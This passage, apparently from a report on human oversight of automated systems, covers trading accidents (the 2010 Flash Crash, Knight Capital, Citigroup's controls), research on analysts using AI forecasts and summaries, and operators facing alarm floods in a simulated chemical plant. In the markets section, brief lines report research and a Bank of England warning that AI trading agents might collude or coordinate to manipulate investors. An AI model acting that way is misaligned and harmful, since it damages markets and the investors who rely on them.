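| Control in London | On 2 May 2022 | By 13 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the value of a basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard block on the value of one order | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard block on share of daily volume, for orders through CitiSmart | None | 95% |
| Price move at which CitiSmart suspends an order | 15% | 5% |

The firm had raised the last of these from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. During the incident it suspended only eight orders.

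All the dated changes in the FCA's account are to automatic controls, not the pop-up. An outside reviewer appointed at the PRA's request found that these changes made a similar incident less likely, but criticised the firm for testing each system separately. Nobody had tested how the later systems would handle an order after a trader wrongly overrode a soft block. Pre-trade checks now seem to be standard elsewhere, at least among firms that trade their own money. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate checks at all ten such firms it examined, although some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them.

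## Trading programs that outran their supervisors in 2010 and 2012

At Citigroup in 2022, a trader approved a wrong order. In two earlier US accidents, trading programs sent orders faster than people could check them, and no typing error was involved. The Flash Crash of 2010 briefly lowered prices across the US share market, and in 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 45 minutes of trading. In both cases people supervised a program but did not approve its individual orders, so they were not in the loop in the strict sense.

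### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell 5–6% in four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained either move. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their staffs released a joint report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report at length.

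The joint report traces the crash to a mutual fund company. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. To protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned, the company started a program at 2:32 p.m. New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

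Prices had been falling all day and buyers were already scarce. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts the program was selling. Other firms bought E-minis while selling the underlying shares to profit from the gap in price, which spread the fall to the share market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

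### Selling more as trading rose

Matching sales to trading volume normally stops a large seller from overwhelming the buyers. The 2010 program followed the actual volume of the previous minute, which included trades that its own sales had triggered. In 2022 Citigroup's CitiSmart instead followed the usual daily volume, which its selling could not change.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. These traders therefore had to resell most of what they bought, often to one another, and every resale added to the volume. As volume rose, the program sold faster, although few of the resales involved anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

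A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times in all before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09(*B* + *ms*) in the next. Its sales settle at

*s* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*).

With *B* at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if every buyer keeps them, about 1,640 if each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, there is no steady rate, and sales grow every minute until the program finishes or the buyers run out. In real trading *B* also changes, but the same 9% setting can clearly be harmless or dangerous depending on what other traders do.

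A price limit would have broken the loop. Someone at the fund company could presumably have stopped the program by hand too, but the steepest part of the fall lasted only about three and a half minutes.

### Five seconds without trading

Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading in the contract at 2:45:28. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. In the last half-second before the pause, sales of only about 1,100 contracts had moved the price by 12.75 index points, or more than 1%.

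Stop Logic pauses trading if executing the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

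The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop orders from ordinary investors. For example, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to Aldrich and colleagues. The joint report found that more than 20,000 trades that afternoon were made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level.

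CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that its safeguards had worked as designed. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they could tell which trades were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary. Both explanations could be partly right, since the pause may have allowed time to sort out the late reports.

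### The dispute over the cause

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. Other traders may take a large sell order as a sign that the price is about to fall, and sell too. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the false order.

Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all orders to sell E-minis on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million over several years (Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). He was sentenced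 to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found almost no relationship between orders that far from the market price and later price movements. Sarao's program also cancelled its orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the guilty plea, because a spoofer can profit from price movements far too small to crash a market.

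*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests another explanation, that firms stopped trading on price gaps between the futures and share markets, which would have left the seller to rely on buyers of futures alone. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. This counts against the idea that a change in their behaviour set off the crash, but it also means that they did nothing unusual to stop it.

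The joint report places the trigger in the futures market. CME Group (2015) denied that this market was the cause, but CME has an obvious interest in the question. The large sale in a nervous market remains the best-supported explanation. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, such a sale can cause a crash without any news. But nobody can rerun the day without the sale or inspect all the algorithms that were trading.

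### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a fault in SMARS developed over nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself. In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the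 work.

The first signs appeared on 1 August at about 8:01 a.m., when orders for trading before the market opened reached SMARS. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails before the 9:30 opening, each naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did might have taken the message as confirmation that everything was in order, because Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

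Those 89 minutes were most of the time Knight had to respond. Before the opening, Knight had received 212 small customer orders meant for the opening auction. The eighth server processed them and kept sending new orders for each one. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own.

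Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or give alerts, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. The unwanted trades collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in less than a second at their average rate, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders.

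Technicians tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response to a software fault, but here it exposed the old Power Peg code on those servers, and they began to send unwanted orders too.

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS without diagnosing the problem. Doing so would have interrupted a program that carried at least 1% of US share trading, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to do it. The SEC concluded that they needed clear instructions. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

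### What misleads algorithms in markets

A trading program's own orders change the prices and volumes it measures. Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume in 75 stocks, whose prices moved by over 5%. In 37 of them, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and prices moved by over 10%. Other programs that treated those movements as information about the companies were wrong. This effect also makes trading programs hard to test on past data, because past prices do not include the market's reaction to the orders the program would have sent.

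Other traders also respond to a program's behaviour, and some try to deceive it, as Sarao did with false orders. A program can also lose out without any fraud. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in seconds when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. This fits a theory that fast traders accept slower traders' offers just before those offers would have been updated. A slow program's offers may therefore be accepted mostly when they are a bad deal for it. Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou of the Wharton School have examined the newer possibility that AI traders coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise (Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026)).

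Patterns that normally hold can fail in a crash. High volume usually means that a large order will find plenty of buyers, but during the Flash Crash volume was high and there were hardly any orders to buy. Extreme days are also too rare and too varied to learn much from. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini had a similar price path and the exchange handled a record number of messages, but no comparable crash occurred.

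Sometimes the data is false. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and quoted prices based on it when the market opened, losing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could make similar errors.

A further danger is that many firms use similar models, so that their mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose *N* firms each buy or sell one unit with equal probability, and the correlation between any two firms' decisions is *r*. The typical size of their combined order, measured by its standard deviation, is

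√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*).

For 100 independent firms, this is 10 units. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 33, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 71. Each firm trades no more than before and would see little reason to worry in its own records.

### Limits, pauses and kill switches

Firms and exchanges can stop a trading program in several ways, which differ in how much a person must do at the time.

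| Control | What sets it off | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit (hard block) | An order that is too large, badly priced or beyond the firm's total limit | Choose the limit beforehand |
| Circuit breaker | A price movement outside a set range | Choose the range beforehand and send new orders during or after the pause |
| Automatic kill switch | A loss, position or number of orders above a limit | Decide when to restart |
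| Manual kill switch | A person's decision | Notice the problem and stop the program in time |

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted six months after the Flash Crash, requires brokers with direct access to US exchanges to have controls that block orders of the wrong price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would push a customer or the firm past a total credit or capital limit. The rule does not require anyone to approve individual orders, but people must review the controls regularly and the chief executive must certify them every year.

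The rule was already in force when Knight's program failed. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught the fault, whatever its cause.

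European rules are more specific. Under the EU's MiFID II directive and a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, a firm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. That rule would have suited Knight's case, because the fault was endless repetition. Staff must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

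These limits might not have stopped the sale that preceded the Flash Crash, because the fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts and its program sent them in small pieces at market prices. Only a control that monitored the whole market could have detected that buyers were disappearing. Circuit breakers are meant to do this, and they work without human approval, like protective relays on a power grid.

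A five-second pause gives other programs time to send new orders, but few people could work out what had happened and respond that quickly. US exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to check their data and decide whether to buy. An unnecessary halt does more harm the longer it lasts, because investors who need to sell cannot.

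Circuit breakers depend on correct data too. In June 2024, wrong price limits from a shared US data system halted trading in dozens of stocks in New York, and shares in the investment company Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of their value. The system's operator said new software may have been responsible.

A manual kill switch remains useful for faults that nobody foresaw, but only if staff recognise the problem in time and have clear authority to stop trading before they understand the cause. Firms can make that easier by agreeing in advance on a threshold, such as a certain size of unexplained position, at which staff must stop trading before investigating.

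### AI agents and the Bank of England

Regulators have recently begun to examine the risks of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was running simulations to see whether AI agents might all sell at once in a crisis (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

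In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Bank is also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

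Most financial firms still use agents mainly to advise. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. The survey also found that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). The survey covers financial services in general, so the figures for trading desks could be quite different.

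In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. But it warned that agents responding to similar information could make money move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent worked as intended. Hall added that trading agents might collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said AI had already increased the risks of volatility and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026).

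A firm's own controls offer little protection against agents that sell together. If a hundred firms each sell within their limits, the market can run out of buyers without any firm's hard block stopping an order or any supervisor seeing anything unusual. Circuit breakers can interrupt the fall, but prices may drop again after the pause if the agents all respond to the same data by selling. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are collaborating on Project Logos, which tests AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets to study such behaviour before it appears in real ones.

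## Analysts and investors working with machine forecasts and summaries

Stock analysts study companies, usually for brokerage firms, and publish price forecasts and recommendations for investors. They work far more slowly than the trading programs that failed in 2010 and 2012, often over days, so they have time to consult a machine. The harder problem is whether the machine's output improves their judgement. Investors who read AI summaries of company reports instead of the reports face the same problem.

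### An AI analyst against 11,341 human ones

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022; final version 2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a machine-learning model that forecasts share prices 12 months ahead. Their data contained 948,054 forecasts by 11,341 analysts on 6,190 companies, and they compared the model with the analysts for the years from 2001 to 2018.

Whenever an analyst published a forecast, the model made its own for the same company, using only public information from before that date. This included past returns and earnings, company accounts, industry and economic data, and the tone of company filings. Cao and colleagues left out analysts' forecasts so the model could not copy them. They trained it on the previous three years, or longer if those years included a falling market. The final forecast combined two methods that build many decision trees with a neural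 network suited to sequential data.

The table compares the 2022 draft with the final version. The figures for the final version come from a 2024 page by Cao's business school, Maryland Smith (*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks*), and from a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

| | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Model closer than the analyst | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Analyst closer than the model, after correction for predictable bias | 48.2% | 46.5% |
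| Combination closer than the model alone | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Analysts' extreme errors that the combination avoided | 76.3% | about 90% |
| Model's extreme errors that the combination avoided | 32.2% | about 40% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the final version predicts returns rather than prices and adds news and social media to the inputs.

The model had a modest lead, which varied a great deal from year to year. In the draft, analysts were closer than the model in only 25.9% of cases in 2001 but in 51.8% in 2010. Analysts who had been in the more accurate half of their profession in each of the previous five years were closer in 49.9% of cases, which made them practically level with the model.

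Part of the analysts' problem was optimism. Their median price forecast was 8% too high, perhaps because their employers wanted business from the companies they covered, or because they needed access to the managers. In the draft, Cao and colleagues estimated that correcting predictable bias would close 69% of the gap between the analysts and an even contest. The same calculation with the final figures gives

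(46.5 − 45.5) / (50 − 45.5) ≈ 22%.

On the newer figures, the model's lack of bias accounted for less than half of its advantage, and the rest presumably came from its ability to process more information.

### What the analysts' forecasts added

Cao and colleagues combined people and machine by giving the model the analysts' forecasts as extra inputs. No analyst read the model's forecast and decided whether to accept it, so the study could not detect automation bias. The inputs also included the average of recent forecasts for the company and a separate average of forecasts from the analysts with the best records. The gain came from adding a group of analysts to the model, so one analyst with the same software might contribute less.

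A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose neither forecast is biased, the model's errors have a standard deviation of *m*, the analyst's have *h*, and the correlation between them is *r*. A simple average of the two forecasts has an error of

½√(*m*² + *h*² + 2*rmh*).

If the model's error is 20% and the analyst's is 22%, the average of their forecasts has an error of about 18% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, which is better than either forecast alone. When the correlation is 0.95, the average has an error of about 21%, which is worse than the model alone. Cao and colleagues' model had an advantage over a simple average because it could learn from past results when to give the analysts more weight.

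The analysts' forecasts were most valuable for companies whose shares seldom trade, whose earnings are volatile, or whose debts put them at risk of financial distress. They were also valuable for companies with many intangible assets, such as research and specialist knowledge. An analyst who has followed such a company for years may know things that its accounts do not show. The model alone did best against analysts when a company had filed many reports, but adding the analysts' forecasts helped as much there as elsewhere.

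The reduction in extreme errors may matter more to an investor than frequent small improvements. Cao and colleagues counted an error as extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the past three years. In their draft, the combined forecast made an extreme error in only 1.3% of the cases where neither the analyst nor the model had made one.

Cao and colleagues also looked for signs that analysts were using machine-processed data themselves. Some data companies sell counts of cars in shops' car parks, taken from satellite images. Once such data became available for a company, the analysts covering it improved relative to the model, but the improvement was significant only if their employers had been hiring AI specialists. The researchers inferred access from dates and job advertisements and did not observe analysts using the data.

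A newer test had the opposite result. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) combined FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial news, with a second language-model program to choose shares. The best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.09. This ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. When the researchers added human analysts' judgements, the best ratio fell to 0.11, below that of the market as a whole. The researchers suggest that the analysts overreacted and reversed their positions too quickly in volatile markets.

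The two studies used analysts' judgements differently. Cao and colleagues' model could learn to give less weight to a poor forecast, whereas a method that lets analysts directly influence which shares to buy has less protection against bad advice. Language models may have an unfair advantage in tests on past data, because their training text can include news of what happened next.

### Analysts with AI at their desks

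Analysts who use AI at work have to read its output on top of their other tasks. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that after FactSet added generative AI to its financial data platform, forecasts by analysts who used the platform became less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

The researchers then had a random forest, one of the tree-based methods in Cao and colleagues' model, make forecasts from essentially the same information. Its accuracy did not fall significantly. They concluded that the information was sound but the analysts had more than they could absorb. The result is weaker evidence against another explanation they considered, that analysts used AI text without reviewing it properly, because such carelessness would affect the analysts' forecasts but not the random forest's.

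Software that curates information can also add to an analyst's reading, as when it brings up twenty more relevant facts. *Generative AI for Analysts* distinguishes the FactSet platform from general AI tools that free an analyst's attention by handling routine tasks.

AI may also influence an analyst's opinions. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 2,328 recommendations from 2020 to 2025 by analysts who began to publish reports with AI-generated content. The companies these analysts upgraded had an average environmental, social and governance (ESG) score of 4.24 before the analysts adopted AI and 4.49 afterwards, and the AI-assisted reports contained more sentences about ESG. The difference in scores is small, and ESG scores may have risen over those years anyway. But when an analyst asks for a neutral summary and receives a slanted one, the influence is harder to notice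 because there is no recommendation to reject.

Fan and Kang, in *When Machine Comes to Town*, examined a large research company that used AI to rate mutual funds its human analysts had not covered. After the company introduced the AI, the analysts' ratings of other funds became better at predicting performance. The analysts cannot simply have copied the AI's ratings, because it rated different funds.

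### Summaries of filings and earnings calls

In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise company disclosures and found that the summaries were often more than 70% shorter. The summaries amplified each document's tone, whether positive or negative, and their tone explained the share price's reaction to the disclosure better than the original's did. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that ChatGPT had removed padding and kept what mattered.

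The study tested the summaries against share prices, and no investor used them to make a decision. Nikolaev withdrew the paper from a preprint server in October 2025. The team had withdrawn another paper that February, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), which reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction of companies' earnings better than analysts did. A policy brief on the same subject, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, is "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request. Some reasons for withdrawing a paper are harmless, but neither result should carry much weight until a new version appears.

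The same three researchers, with David Kim and Eric So, have also tested summaries on people. LeCompte describes their December 2024 paper in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. The researchers used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 200 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2022. They randomly assigned each participant the raw transcript, a GPT-4o summary for experts or one for beginners. Each participant then predicted the next year's earnings for two anonymous companies and divided an imaginary $1,000 between the companies' shares and cash.

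Summaries that matched the reader's level improved the accuracy of earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others, compared with raw transcripts. MIT News also reports that investors with GPT-4o summaries earned higher returns, but the money was imaginary and LeCompte notes that the returns exclude trading costs. Some of the benefit may have come from participants skimming the long transcripts, so a professional who normally reads them in full would have less to gain.

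Beginners gained less from the summaries than experts did, so the gap between them widened. But Xiumin Martin, who studies ChatGPT's effect on trading, said in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) that free tools appear to be narrowing the information gap between large institutions and some private investors. Both could be true, because an expert in the experiment may still be a private investor who could never afford an institution's software.

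How much time a summary saves depends on whether the reader returns to the original. At 240 words a minute, an 8,000-word transcript takes about 33 minutes to read, and a summary 70% shorter takes 10. Checking every claim in the summary against the transcript would use up most of the 23 minutes saved. *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, which appears to be the GPT-4o experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, lists the time participants take as a secondary outcome.

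### What a summary leaves out

A summary with a stronger tone than its source may have left out the qualifications. Suppose a company reports that sales rose 10% but that most of the increase came from one customer. A summary that mentions only the rise is accurate but more positive than the report, and it may even match the share price's movement that day. An investor deciding whether to hold the shares for ten years would still want to know that the increase depended largely on one customer.

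Summaries can direct investors' attention. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* reports a field experiment in China in which investors saw AI summaries of randomly selected companies' annual reports before online meetings with managers. Companies with summaries received 46% more questions than those without, according to the programme of ABFER's *Annual Conference*, a meeting of finance researchers. More of the questions came from less experienced investors, and managers gave longer answers.

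The questions also followed the topics in the summaries more closely. Investors may still have asked at least as many questions about other topics as before, because the total number of questions had risen by 46%. If half of all questions had previously concerned other topics, that share would have to fall below about 34% before the number of such questions fell. Leaving a topic out of a summary is more dangerous when nobody else is likely to raise it.

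Professional investors may develop a similar blind spot. Huang and You (2026) found that mutual funds that adopted AI gathered more information about companies' short-term prospects and less about their long-term ones. Share prices then became a better guide to near-term earnings but a worse one to longer-term value.

### Live funds and overrides

Very little of this evidence comes from live trading desks. Cao and colleagues used past forecasts, the GPT-4o experiment used imaginary money, and the studies of working analysts examined their published reports and ratings. None of these studies observed a trader accepting or rejecting a trade proposed by a model.

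Hedge funds provide evidence from trading with real money. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025) found that funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds in the early years, but that the advantage later shrank, even for early adopters. They identified these funds from regulatory disclosures, job advertisements and descriptions of strategies, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. The AI funds' returns also moved together less than those of other funds, which somewhat eases the fear that similar models will all sell at once. But the comparison cannot show how much the managers contributed, because it does not separate funds that always follow their models from funds that sometimes overrule them.

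The best-known advice on overruling a model is anecdotal and comes from Jim Simons, founder of the hedge fund firm Renaissance. He said that its traders "slavishly follow the model" however clever or stupid its decisions seem. Alpha Architect (2014) quotes him in an essay that urges investors to rely on models rather than experts. Renaissance's success shows that the policy can work with a very good model, but such essays are less likely to mention firms that followed a bad model until they failed.

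A trading firm could measure the value of overrides by recording each trade the model proposed, what the trader did instead and the profit or loss on both. The comparison is easiest for small trades, which barely move the price. Even then, luck would obscure the answer for a long time. Suppose overrides gain 0.25% per trade on average but individual results have a standard deviation of 5%. For the average gain to equal two standard errors, the firm would need

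(2 × 5 / 0.25)² = 1,600 overrides,

assuming their results are independent. A trader who overrode the model once every working day would need more than six years to reach that number, by which time the firm would probably have replaced the model.

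## Alarm floods and AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

A serious fault can leave control-room operators only minutes to respond, just when they have the most to read. It can cause an alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive in a short period than an operator can read and act on. An experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant tested two ways to help operators, making the alarm list easier to use and adding software that recommends what to do.

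### How one fault sets off many alarms

Most plant alarms sound when a single measurement crosses a fixed limit, so a fault that spreads through connected equipment sets off one alarm after another. If a cooling-water pump fails, a low-flow alarm may sound first, followed by high-temperature alarms in the heat exchanger, the reactor and the equipment downstream. Unlike most sepsis alerts, nearly all of these alarms may be correct, because the measurements are outside their limits, but only one or two indicate what the operator needs to do.

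The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with what Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction". Kemeny chaired the President's Commission on the accident, which found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so even on a normal day operators had to pick out new warnings among dozens of old ones.

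On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and problems built up over several hours. During the morning, staff shut down every unit but one. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government note from Direction risques chimiques, reports that a low-level alarm in the remaining unit led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room's screens showed it as open, and several vessels overfilled. Operators eventually tried to vent the excess to a flare, but a corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid, according to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

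The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the problems, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. A display comparing flow into and out of the unit might have exposed the shut valve, whatever the valve's own indicator showed.

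The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends documenting the response each alarm requires and limiting the number of alarms to what an operator can monitor. These steps are the core of alarm rationalisation, in which engineers review a plant's alarms to keep only those that need action and make the critical ones stand out.

### Four versions of a control room

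Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group a different set of tools for running the simulated plant. They analysed the results of 87 volunteers.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
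| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the set-up in more detail. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and their average age was 25. After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each of them ran a plant with 80 possible alarms through three faults:

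1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter and form a flammable mixture.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and adjust a pump to keep up the tank's pressure in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller fails in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's product. The operator cannot repair the fault from the control room and has to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test, while a colleague works on the equipment. This fault causes an alarm flood.

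The comparison between Group 1 and Group 2 mainly tested whether it helps to make critical alarms stand out, rather than to remove the others. The display the researchers built marked alarms red, orange or yellow by priority, and the number of alarms in the flood did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers nevertheless describe the change between groups as alarm rationalisation that filters out non-critical alarms.

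### Coloured alarms and on-screen procedures

The colours made little difference in the two easier faults. In the first, Group 2 had fewer alarms than Group 1 (p = 0.033) and acknowledged more of them (p = 0.015). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the colours had no effect. In the second fault, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

In the alarm flood, Group 2 had a lower error rate (p = 0.034), where an error meant letting the reactor reach its more serious high-temperature alarm. Group 2 also had a longer "response time" (p = 0.002). Longer is better for this fault, because Amazu and colleagues defined response time as the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, although they at one point treat the longer time as a drawback.

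Group 2 did worse on one measure, the accuracy of its temperature settings during the alarm flood (p = 0.008). The researchers calculated accuracy from the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure. A participant who kept adjusting the cooling as conditions changed could score badly and still protect the reactor, so this result matters less than the error rate.

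Observations during the tests suggest why colours could help. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some people in Group 1 followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical. They went back to the right one only after the first had failed, and they may not have time to do that in an alarm flood.

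Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had mixed effects. In the first fault, Group 3, which used the screen, responded faster than Group 2, which used paper (p = 0.029). In the second, Group 3 had fewer poor results but fewer of the best ones (p = 0.045). During the alarm flood, it acknowledged fewer alarms (p = 0.005), and its error rate did not differ significantly from Group 2's (p = 0.555). The on-screen procedures were arranged by plant section and alarm, so participants still had to decide which alarm to look up.

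### How the AI adviser works

The AI adviser in Group 4 combined two programs, neither of them a language model. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*.

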